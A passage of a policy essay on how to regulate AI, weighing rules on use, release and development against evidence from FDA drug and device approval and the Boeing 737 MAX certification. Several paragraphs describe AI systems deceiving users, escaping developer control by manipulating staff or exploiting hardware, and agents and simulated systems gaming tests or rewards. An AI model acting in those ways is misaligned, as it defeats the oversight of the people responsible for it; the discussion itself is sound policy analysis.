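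This argument is convincing for misuse, the essay's main subject, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. A tendency to deceive users, for instance, would carry over into every application of a model, so it makes sense to look for it in the model itself.

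Ng extends the analogy to size, comparing a regulator who judges models by the computation used to train them to one who judges motors by horsepower, when a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor can each run equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. But size matters more for AI than this suggests, because a small model may be unable to do the dangerous task at all. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it was too good at breaking into computers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, observed in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that this skill was about what one would expect from the model's size and training.

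Ng also argued that making security flaws easier to find favours the defender. Anthropic did work with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase to patch flaws that Mythos had found, but those companies had a head start only because Anthropic had not released the model to everyone.

### Tools that act on their own

A motor stays under its buyer's control. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly assumes that AI is a tool people can control without drastic policies. If that is wrong about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, rules on use are much less attractive.

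Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that the way product law divides responsibility between maker and user fails for AI agents. The maker of an ordinary product is at fault if it does harm when used as advertised, and the user is at fault if they misuse it. But an agent may follow instructions so vague that nobody chose what it did, work for many users at once, or escape everyone's control. Leicht doubts that strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would solve the problem. It encourages care only if the company can predict and reduce the harm, and otherwise it may only discourage companies from deploying agents.

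Lawmakers could repair part of this chain by applying to whoever runs an agent a rule similar to the one courts already apply to employers, who are held responsible for much of what their employees do at work, even when they did not order it. That would settle who pays, but it would do less about a model that escapes its developer's control during internal deployment, a gap in product rules that Leicht also points out.

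Some of that gap depends on how the law defines deployment. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), proposes regulating deployment but not release, to protect open-source developers who publish their weights. If the law counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, such a rule would also cover internal agents.

Leicht also argues that product rules can't weigh harms in one field against benefits in another. For example, the knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also make it useful to criminals. This is a fair criticism of liability, under which a company gets no credit for the people it has helped. Drug regulators do weigh benefits against risks, but usually for one disease at a time.

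### A model with no single use

A law on uses of AI has to specify which ones it covers, and a broad definition can burden far more people than a law on a few developers would. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that covered AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

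Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also start from the fact that models are general-purpose, but reach the opposite conclusion. One model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which carry very different risks. A rule for the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky, so regulators fall back on measurable properties of the model, such as its size.

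Which side has the stronger case depends on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest asking how much context anyone needs to recognise it. Whether a fake video is satire or disinformation depends on how people share it, so a rule close to the user can be more precise. But someone then has to monitor users, and the companies able to do so may lack the money or the motive. Rules earlier in the supply chain are less precise and suit harms that look the same in every context. Curl and Rozenshtein also see more value in prevention when a harm is fast or irreversible.

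Regulators don't have to choose a single stage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, answers Ng with the example of medicines: companies must show that a drug is safe, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have separate duties. Product regulators can act before a product is in use, as they do with drug trials. The motor analogy gives a good reason to regulate applications such as blenders, but it doesn't show that this is enough.

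### Checking the model before release

One argument for checking models, made in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, is that a developer knows more about its model than its customers do and, unlike them, can change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. If a few models support a large part of the economy, a fault in one of them could also cause failures in many places at once. *Certified Safe* adds that developers all follow much the same sequence of steps, so one set of checkpoints could serve for all of them. But a check at release works only if the tests detect the danger and the model doesn't change too much afterwards.

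General-purpose models are difficult to regulate because they are hard to test and can change after release. Someone testing a system that screens job applicants knows its task, can define the inputs it will receive, and can publish a test that others can repeat. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lack all three advantages. Models also change after release, as Carpenter and Ezell noted, especially when the weights are public. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that removing a model's safeguards by further training can cost as little as $200. For a model that others can retrain, a regulator would have to judge what they could turn it into as well as how it behaved when tested.

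Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several technology companies, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that society punishes people for harmful acts and should treat AI the same way, with continuous assessment of what systems do in the real world. No test before release can show what a model will do with a tool that nobody has invented yet. But the comparison supports less than it seems to, because Stoica's own examples include driving and medicine, which both require a licence first, and he accepts testing before release as a baseline. The threat of punishment also works only on people the authorities can find, which may exclude an anonymous user who has downloaded the weights.

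A regulator must also decide which models to check. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold for training computation. Companies may also change their methods to avoid a technical rule. According to Wang and colleagues, European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one way of altering DNA. Seed producers turned instead to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be no safer.

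A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid that problem, but a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies instead of models, such as companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Some AI risks also come from combinations that a check on each model would miss, such as a capable agent without knowledge of bioweapons working with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

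Wang and colleagues still allow technical rules on models as a last resort. They require that the risk be severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, that rules on use be impractical, and that the benefits exceed the costs. A model that might escape its developer's control could meet those conditions, but a check at release might come too late.

### Starting during development

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) of AI Impacts, a research group, makes two arguments for starting regulation earlier. The first is that nobody can reliably check a finished AI system, because good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. In one experiment, a researcher studying simulated evolution tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise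 the test and stop reproducing until it was over. In another, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object, and the robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

These small systems show that training can produce ways around a test without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen with a frontier model. Even if tests are unreliable, rules don't necessarily have to start before a model exists, because a regulator could refuse to allow release or ask how the developer had made the model.

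Korzekwa also argues that an AI system can do serious harm before anyone deploys it. A system trained to pursue goals may try to gain influence outside its test environment, by manipulating staff or exploiting flaws in hardware, and its developer may not notice. Escape might not take great intelligence. In 1988 the Morris worm, a simple self-copying program, reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. An AI system that gained influence on its own would violate the product model's assumption that it has none until somebody grants it. Korzekwa still thinks product rules could form part of a good regime, especially early on.

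This does require earlier rules if such an escape is likely enough, but Ng thinks it is extremely unlikely. Ng's statement includes a rough estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century. It multiplies a chance below 1 in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue, below 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to stop it, and below 1 in 100 that it gains the means to wipe out humanity, which gives less than 1 in 10 million. Ng offers the figures only to illustrate the method, but the result depends heavily on the figures chosen. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened, and a system able to evade the others would probably also be better at gaining the means. If the three figures were 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. Escapes that fell far short of extinction could also justify early rules.

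The Centre for Future Generations, like Carpenter and Ezell, warns that model weights could be stolen. It adds that they can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA model did. The centre therefore wants governments to define systems that nobody may build and to require safety guarantees before development starts. But several of the risks it raises are better handled with narrower measures. Stronger security protects weights from theft, and limits on publishing them make later modification harder. A ban on building a system makes sense mainly when no safeguard would be adequate once the system existed.

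Rules that apply during development also have a measurement problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that deceptive or otherwise dangerous tendencies are likely to arise during training and that users could do little about them, but they point out that a model's abilities are also hardest to determine at that stage.

### Harmless work and concentrated power

Rules that start before training would delay harmless projects. Wang and colleagues note that a threshold based on computation could include climate models, which use enormous amounts of computing power. The cost of compliance might also fall hardest on small developers. Howard, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), argues that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest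 in AI start-ups, makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. A high spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would answer much of this objection, though a small firm could still build something dangerous while spending less.

Ball's objection to licensing is harder to answer. General-purpose AI creates so many kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to bioweapons, that he struggles to imagine a single licensing body that could deal with them all. He also argues that the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on that body, and that it would have too much power over such a basic technology. His objection is to FDA-style licensing, so it applies to a veto on release as well as a veto on training. It is weaker against a licence confined to a few catastrophic risks, because the agency would need to understand much less, though it could still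 stop a company's most important project.

Power is concentrated even without an agency, since a few companies already make the decisions. Ball himself rejects laissez-faire. He wants companies to disclose more about the most serious risks, government specialists to test models, and independent organisations to inspect the largest developers' security and verify their safety claims. These inspections would cover development but wouldn't give anyone a veto.

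### Ideas, experiments and training runs

People on both sides often conflate the claim that AI development is dangerous with the claim that it is basic research. Ng's letter against SB 1047 opens by defending everyone's freedom to do basic AI research, but the final version of the bill covered only models that took at least $100 million of computation to train. A project of that size may include research, but much of the work is industrial engineering, such as preparing data and repairing failures. Such a project could be dangerous even if it taught nobody anything new, because a powerful model trained with a known recipe could still be stolen.

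Other AI work produces ideas that can be published in a paper, such as a more efficient way to train. An idea is very easy to copy and may do no harm until someone builds something with it. Experiments fall between ideas and the systems built from them. Many are small runs on ordinary equipment, but a researcher might also train a model to deceive people to study how to detect deception. Whether that is safe depends more on the model's abilities and who can get access to it than on the size of the run.

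In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose different rules for engineering and for scientific findings. Companies would need approval to train and to release models, while the government could classify dangerous findings as secret, as it does with some nuclear research. Mark and Scher expect the US Constitution's free speech protection to cover research and probably algorithms, but not model weights. They think courts would probably accept approval rules with proper procedures. A ban on publishing research would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

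Korzekwa's argument about harm before deployment and the argument from theft both assume that development is dangerous, but not that it is basic research. Appeals to scientific freedom do assume that it is basic research, and they are much stronger against restrictions on papers and small experiments than against security rules for a billion-dollar training run. Comparisons with the oversight of hazardous biology assume both, because they concern research that is itself dangerous. Ball's worry about concentrated power assumes neither, since a licensing body could also have too much power over ordinary engineering. Ng's motor analogy assumes that development is not dangerous, whether or not it is research.

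Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that AI systems might discover designs that need much less computation. A university laboratory could then train a model that now requires a huge datacentre, and rules on large training runs would not cover it. To prevent such a model, a regulator would have to control experiments or the publication of ideas, and scientific freedom is a much stronger objection to those controls than to rules on large training runs.

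## Statistical studies of drug and device approval

In the argument over licensing AI, supporters of approval point to disasters the FDA prevented, and critics point to treatments it delayed or kept off the market. Economists and political scientists have tried for more than fifty years to measure these effects, but the harm from approving a bad drug is much easier to document than the harm from rejecting a good one. People injured by an approved drug can be identified and often hire lawyers, while nobody can tell which patients a rejected drug would have saved.

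### New drugs before and after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the drug amendments of 1962. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a chemical new to the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number might have fallen without the law, so Peltzman estimated what companies would otherwise have done. The model assumes that they develop more drugs when they expect to sell more medicine, and fewer when many drugs are already available:

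n = a + bX + cP − kN.

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year. X and P are the logarithms of prescriptions sold and of spending on doctors about two years earlier, and N is the number of new drugs introduced since 1945. Peltzman estimated a, b, c and k using data from 1948 to 1962, then put in the later values of X and P. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced.

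Fifteen years of data are not much for estimating four numbers. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's formula reproduces that drop, but this is weak support because the formula was fitted partly to those years.

A comparison with Britain is more persuasive. For every new drug in Britain, the United States had 1.13 in 1960–61 but only 0.52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. The formula implies a fall of 66% for the later period. Economists soon disputed the cause, starting with McGuire, Nelson and Spavins's 1975 comment in the same journal as the original, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One rival explanation is that chemists had already made the easy discoveries. That should have hurt British companies too, so it can't easily explain why the United States fell behind. The law probably caused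 a large part of the American decline, but Peltzman's conclusion that it caused all of it is much less secure.

A fall in new drugs could be good if the missing ones would not have worked, since Congress wanted to stop companies from selling ineffective drugs. Peltzman estimated how much patients gained from new drugs, mainly by using data on their purchases, and checked the estimate against expert ratings. He found that the benefits lost on effective drugs greatly exceeded the money saved on ineffective ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases. But the paper leaves safety to a longer study, so this figure does not include the benefit of any disasters the law prevented.

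The amendments tightened the requirements for selling a drug and the rules on research at the same time, so Peltzman's comparison can't separate the costs of the two changes. Anyone who uses the result to predict the cost of checking AI models at release, or of supervising their development, has to guess how much each change contributed.

*Peltzman Revisited* looks at two recent cases in which the FDA made approval easier or faster. After a 2017 law reduced the barriers to making generic drugs, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies discourage companies from inventing new drugs, but by the paper's estimate consumers still gained overall. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought far larger benefits. Neither case shows that the FDA should review an ordinary new drug less strictly, because a generic copies a drug that doctors already know, and each month of waiting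 during the pandemic did exceptional harm.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Complaints about slow reviews led Congress in 1992 to let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for deadlines on its decisions. The agency now has six months for drugs that meet an urgent medical need and ten months for most others, a limit that dates from 1997. With these deadlines in place, researchers could study whether hurrying a regulator makes its decisions worse.

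In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. The corrected figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. A drug counted as having a severe problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

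Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but with so few cases, a handful of errors can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said the FDA's own records also omitted many.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the question again over a longer period and with more measures of harm, including safety alerts. They found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved at those times again had more problems. They suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the last stage of their work, when they settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. If so, haste can let bad drugs through, and it may also leave doctors with inadequate warnings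 about good ones.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 paper's data in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. They report that the 2012 paper contained clear errors and omitted obvious factors that could affect both timing and safety. After they corrected for these, the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

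A drug with a worrying side effect may take longer to review, so the side effect could explain both why the review reached the deadline and why the drug later needed a warning. Drugs were not assigned to the deadline at random, so no analysis of these approvals can fully rule this out. There is fairly strong evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, but only suggestive evidence that they make the decisions less safe.

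### How strict a trial should be

Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on 25 of the most lethal diseases to calculate the figure that would minimise the total harm from the regulator's mistakes. They found the usual rule much too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments and too lax for some milder ones.

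The working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), rates the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, and the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. By these scores, rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad for each patient as approving an ineffective one with side effects.

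The trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and the difference between the groups gives a score. The score averages 0 if the drug does nothing and D if it works, with random variation around either figure. D is larger in a larger trial. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the regulator should approve it when the score exceeds

λ = D/2 − ln(R)/D,

where R is the cost of rejecting a good drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one. When the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the threshold lies halfway between 0 and D. A larger R lowers the threshold.

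The calculation also gives the best size for the trial. More patients make the result more reliable, but they delay a good drug for everyone and expose more volunteers to a bad one. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes D about 2.83. With R at about 10, the threshold is roughly 0.6. A useless drug would exceed it by chance 28% of the time, and a drug that works would exceed it almost 99% of the time. In a trial of the same size, the usual threshold of 1.96 would let through only 2.5% of useless drugs but reject 19% of those that work.

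| Disease | Severity | Americans affected | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 185,000 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 2,414 | 1.2% |

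The published version gives ranges instead of single figures, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If 60% did, the best figure for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo. If only 30% did, the formula gives about 19% for a trial of the same size. The model also assumes that every drug has equally bad side effects, and that companies would keep testing the same mixture of drugs under a more lenient rule. Companies might bring forward more doubtful drugs, as the theory of approval predicts, which would lower the share that work.

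Regulators have become more willing to use such prior estimates openly. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post by a statistician who had co-written a medical journal article on the subject, notes that the agency's draft describes the prior as information from before the study, not as a subjective belief. This approach helps when earlier trials exist, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a death from disease against an injury from treatment, which is partly a moral question. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could propose the weights, while FDA officials would still make the decisions.

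### The first device of its kind

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) found that the first high-risk medical device in a product category spent 34% longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates that a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that being first was an advantage in the approval process.

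Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The delay came mostly from uncertainty about the approval procedure, such as what evidence the agency would want. Small companies seem to have avoided going first. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that financially constrained firms were between 25% and 52% less common among pioneers than among the firms that followed them.

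Stern's data include only devices that the FDA approved, so they leave out projects that companies abandoned because approval looked too slow. Companies also choose whether to go first, and small ones may hold back for reasons unrelated to the FDA. The length of a review also doesn't show whether the FDA used the extra months to find any dangerous devices. Still, if procedure causes much of the delay, a regulator could shorten reviews by publishing its requirements early, without accepting weaker evidence of safety.

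### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence on how easier approval affects safety comes from device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied two kinds of move. In 13 cases, the FDA moved a type from class III, the strictest, to class II on its own initiative. In 1995, it also moved many low-risk types from class II to class I, which ended their review before sale. Rogers compared each type with similar types that had not moved, before and after the change.

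After devices moved from class III to class II, patents and applications to the FDA rose by about 200% relative to the comparison group, and the number of firms entering the market for the first time rose tenfold. Prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 40%, although that figure comes from one university hospital system and only five device types. Some kinds of injury became more common, but the increases were not statistically significant, and with just 13 cases the study could easily have missed a real increase.

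More surprisingly, reports of harm fell significantly after moves from class II to class I. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits, because FDA approval often protects a manufacturer from claims that its design was defective, and a class I device has no such protection. Safety improved most at large firms. This fits the explanation, since a small firm can escape a large claim by going bankrupt. Patents also mentioned safety more often after the rules changed.

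The newest version, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), reaches similar conclusions. Severe injuries did not increase after deregulation, and they declined for mature technologies and where firms faced more liability.

Rogers counted reports of harm per device type each year, not per patient. A device that became more popular could produce more reports without becoming more dangerous. Rogers argues that adjusting for use would make deregulation look even safer. A more serious limitation is that the FDA relaxes its rules only for established device types, after it has collected years of safety data. The study is good evidence that regulators can keep strict rules for too long, but it is little help in judging whether they should have been lenient at the start. In slides published by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, Rogers describes the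 case for checking high-risk, radical technologies before sale as compelling.

### Research promised for later

A regulator can approve a product sooner if it can rely on the company to keep studying it afterwards. For drugs approved in 2008, Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of 26 out of 85 research commitments (31%) fulfilled after five years. The People's Pharmacy, an American consumer health site, quotes a more reassuring figure from FDA staff, who reported that 88% of required studies were on their original schedule in the 2015 financial year.

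Both figures can be true, since a study can be on schedule for years without producing an answer. Neither shows how many of the unfinished studies would have changed a doctor's decision. But the FDA acknowledged that it had never fined a company for failing to complete these studies, so companies had little to fear from delay.

A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to demand studies after approval and to change labels. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes an analysis of 560 drugs approved over nearly two decades, which found that the law made no significant difference to the overall time before the agency first acted on a safety problem, although some kinds of action came sooner. This measure is hard to interpret because earlier action might mean that the FDA was watching more closely or that the drugs were worse.

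### Applying the results to AI

The tradeoff between delay and safety applies to AI as much as to drugs, and so does the principle that a test should be stricter when a mistaken approval would do more harm. If approving a bad product were 1,000 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the pancreatic cancer formula would raise the threshold from 0.6 to about 3.9 for a trial of the same size, and the regulator would reject 85% of good products. If the drug company enrolled about four times as many patients, 95% of good products would pass. Running an AI evaluation four times as often wouldn't help in the same way if a dangerous model would pass every time.

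The size of the losses from delay may be quite different for AI. The 7.2-month delay in Stern's study is 16% to 21% of the time that the maker of a new device can expect to have the market to itself. For a frontier model, the same delay could last the whole time that the model is among the best available, so developers would object strongly. The public might lose much less, because people could keep using the previous model and would miss only the improvement. If every model waited six months, users would always be six months behind, but they would not fall further behind each year unless the delay also slowed research. A rule that applied only to release might not slow research much, because developers could still use new models in their own work.

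Peltzman's estimate concerns a different loss, that of drugs companies never introduced. Requiring approval for AI could likewise lead developers to abandon some models, or discourage small companies from trying. A study of how long reviews take would not measure either loss.

Measuring the benefits of AI approval would be even harder. Drug harms fall mainly on the people who take the drug, and doctors know many of the signs to look for. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. There are also far fewer frontier models than drugs to compare. The deadline study needed 314 drugs and 13 years to find about two dozen with severe problems. If developers released 20 frontier models a year, researchers would need almost 16 years to collect 314, and the first and last would have very little in common.

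Rogers's finding about lawsuits applies only partly to AI. It suggests that an AI law should state whether approval protects a developer from being sued, because such protection could remove a good reason to be careful. But lawsuits improved the safety of simple, familiar devices, where victims could identify the manufacturer and the manufacturer could usually afford to pay. Those conditions are least likely to hold for the AI harms that people fear most.

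Rare disasters are hard to study in any industry. If stricter approval prevents one catastrophe every 50 years on average, there is an 85% chance that it prevents none in an eight-year period such as the one Peltzman studied after 1962. Even a perfect study of those years would probably find no benefit. The value of the products lost to regulation is also hard to measure. Researchers can estimate that about 25 drugs a year were missing, but they can't identify those drugs or show whether one would have been a major cure.

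Most of these studies also count harm only after a product goes on sale, so they would miss injuries like those thalidomide caused in the United States, which happened at the research stage.

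## Accident and recall investigations in aviation and medical devices

Accident inquiries can show how a regulator came to approve a particular dangerous product, which statistical studies can't do because they compare hundreds of products at once. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and an international panel examined the safety paperwork. The MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA had approved half a century earlier, and Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. AI developers work in a similar way, releasing a stream of modified models and doing most of the testing themselves.

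### A new function on an old certificate

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, which extends an existing approval to a changed design. Under the FAA's "changed product rule", changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, must normally meet current standards, while the rest can keep older ones. A manufacturer can seek an exception if meeting a current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. Boeing obtained an exception for a system, common on new designs since 1982, that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA accepted that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

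The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

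Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes the result as "a much more aggressive system". Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of the safety documents it gave the FAA, to describe the wider role.

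The safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected pilots to correct without difficulty. But those timings came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support them, and cited several in which pilots took much longer. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic", but no rule required Boeing to tell the FAA.

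Boeing also made the reliability target easier to meet. A failure classed as "hazardous" must have a probability no higher than about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 10⁻³, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in the unusual conditions where the failure would be hazardous. MCAS could then fail 1,000 times as often, or about 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour, and still meet the target. But both crashes began in an ordinary climb after take-off. The panel objected that the guidance behind the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

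### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

In delegated certification, Boeing employees make findings for the FAA as the agency's authorised representatives. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit in 2019. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to cover five families of aircraft. The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS.

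These representatives worked for the company whose designs they were judging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its procedures, Boeing also instructed the representatives to try to settle technical problems inside the company before taking them to FAA engineers.

The House committee documented several occasions when representatives at Boeing knew of a problem and apparently did not tell the agency. In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed. In 2015 and 2016, representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly, but Boeing left both weaknesses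 in the design.

Hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Other groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, but none was in a good position to see what the system could do.

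### Two crashes in five months

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a rebuilt sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry left out how they had regained control. The next day's crew didn't have that information, and their manual didn't mention MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

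Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people and raising the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

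Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash, and the FAA later shut down the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the sensor. But the second aircraft had no known faults before its last flight. Sensors do fail, so an airliner should be able to survive one bad reading.

### The verdicts and the 2020 law

The Democratic staff who wrote the House committee's report accused the FAA of "regulatory capture". They found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, in one case on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. They also argued that the rules were at fault if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

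The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on staff shortages, poor communication and a process that considered changes one at a time. It found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes would interact across the aircraft. The panel did not object to delegation, which most aviation regulators use, but believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer MCAS. A committee appointed by the US Transportation Department was less critical, reporting in January 2020 that the certification system was sound and that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

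That last point may well be right, because a review for a new type certificate could have missed the same fault if it relied on the same incomplete documents. The FAA's main problem was that it didn't know how MCAS had changed. Congress addressed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can reject individual representatives, who now have a right to speak directly to its engineers. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) adds that the law requires more documentation of safety assessments and more attention to how crews behave.

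In October 2026 the MAX 10 became the first airliner to pass under the full requirements of the law, after almost 1,000 test flights and changes to its angle-of-attack system. It also received an amended type certificate, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), so manufacturers can still build on an old approval, though they may have to wait longer for the amended one. According to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), Boeing had unveiled the aircraft in 2017, and more than 30 airlines and other customers were waiting for 1,555 of them.

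### Delegation since the crashes

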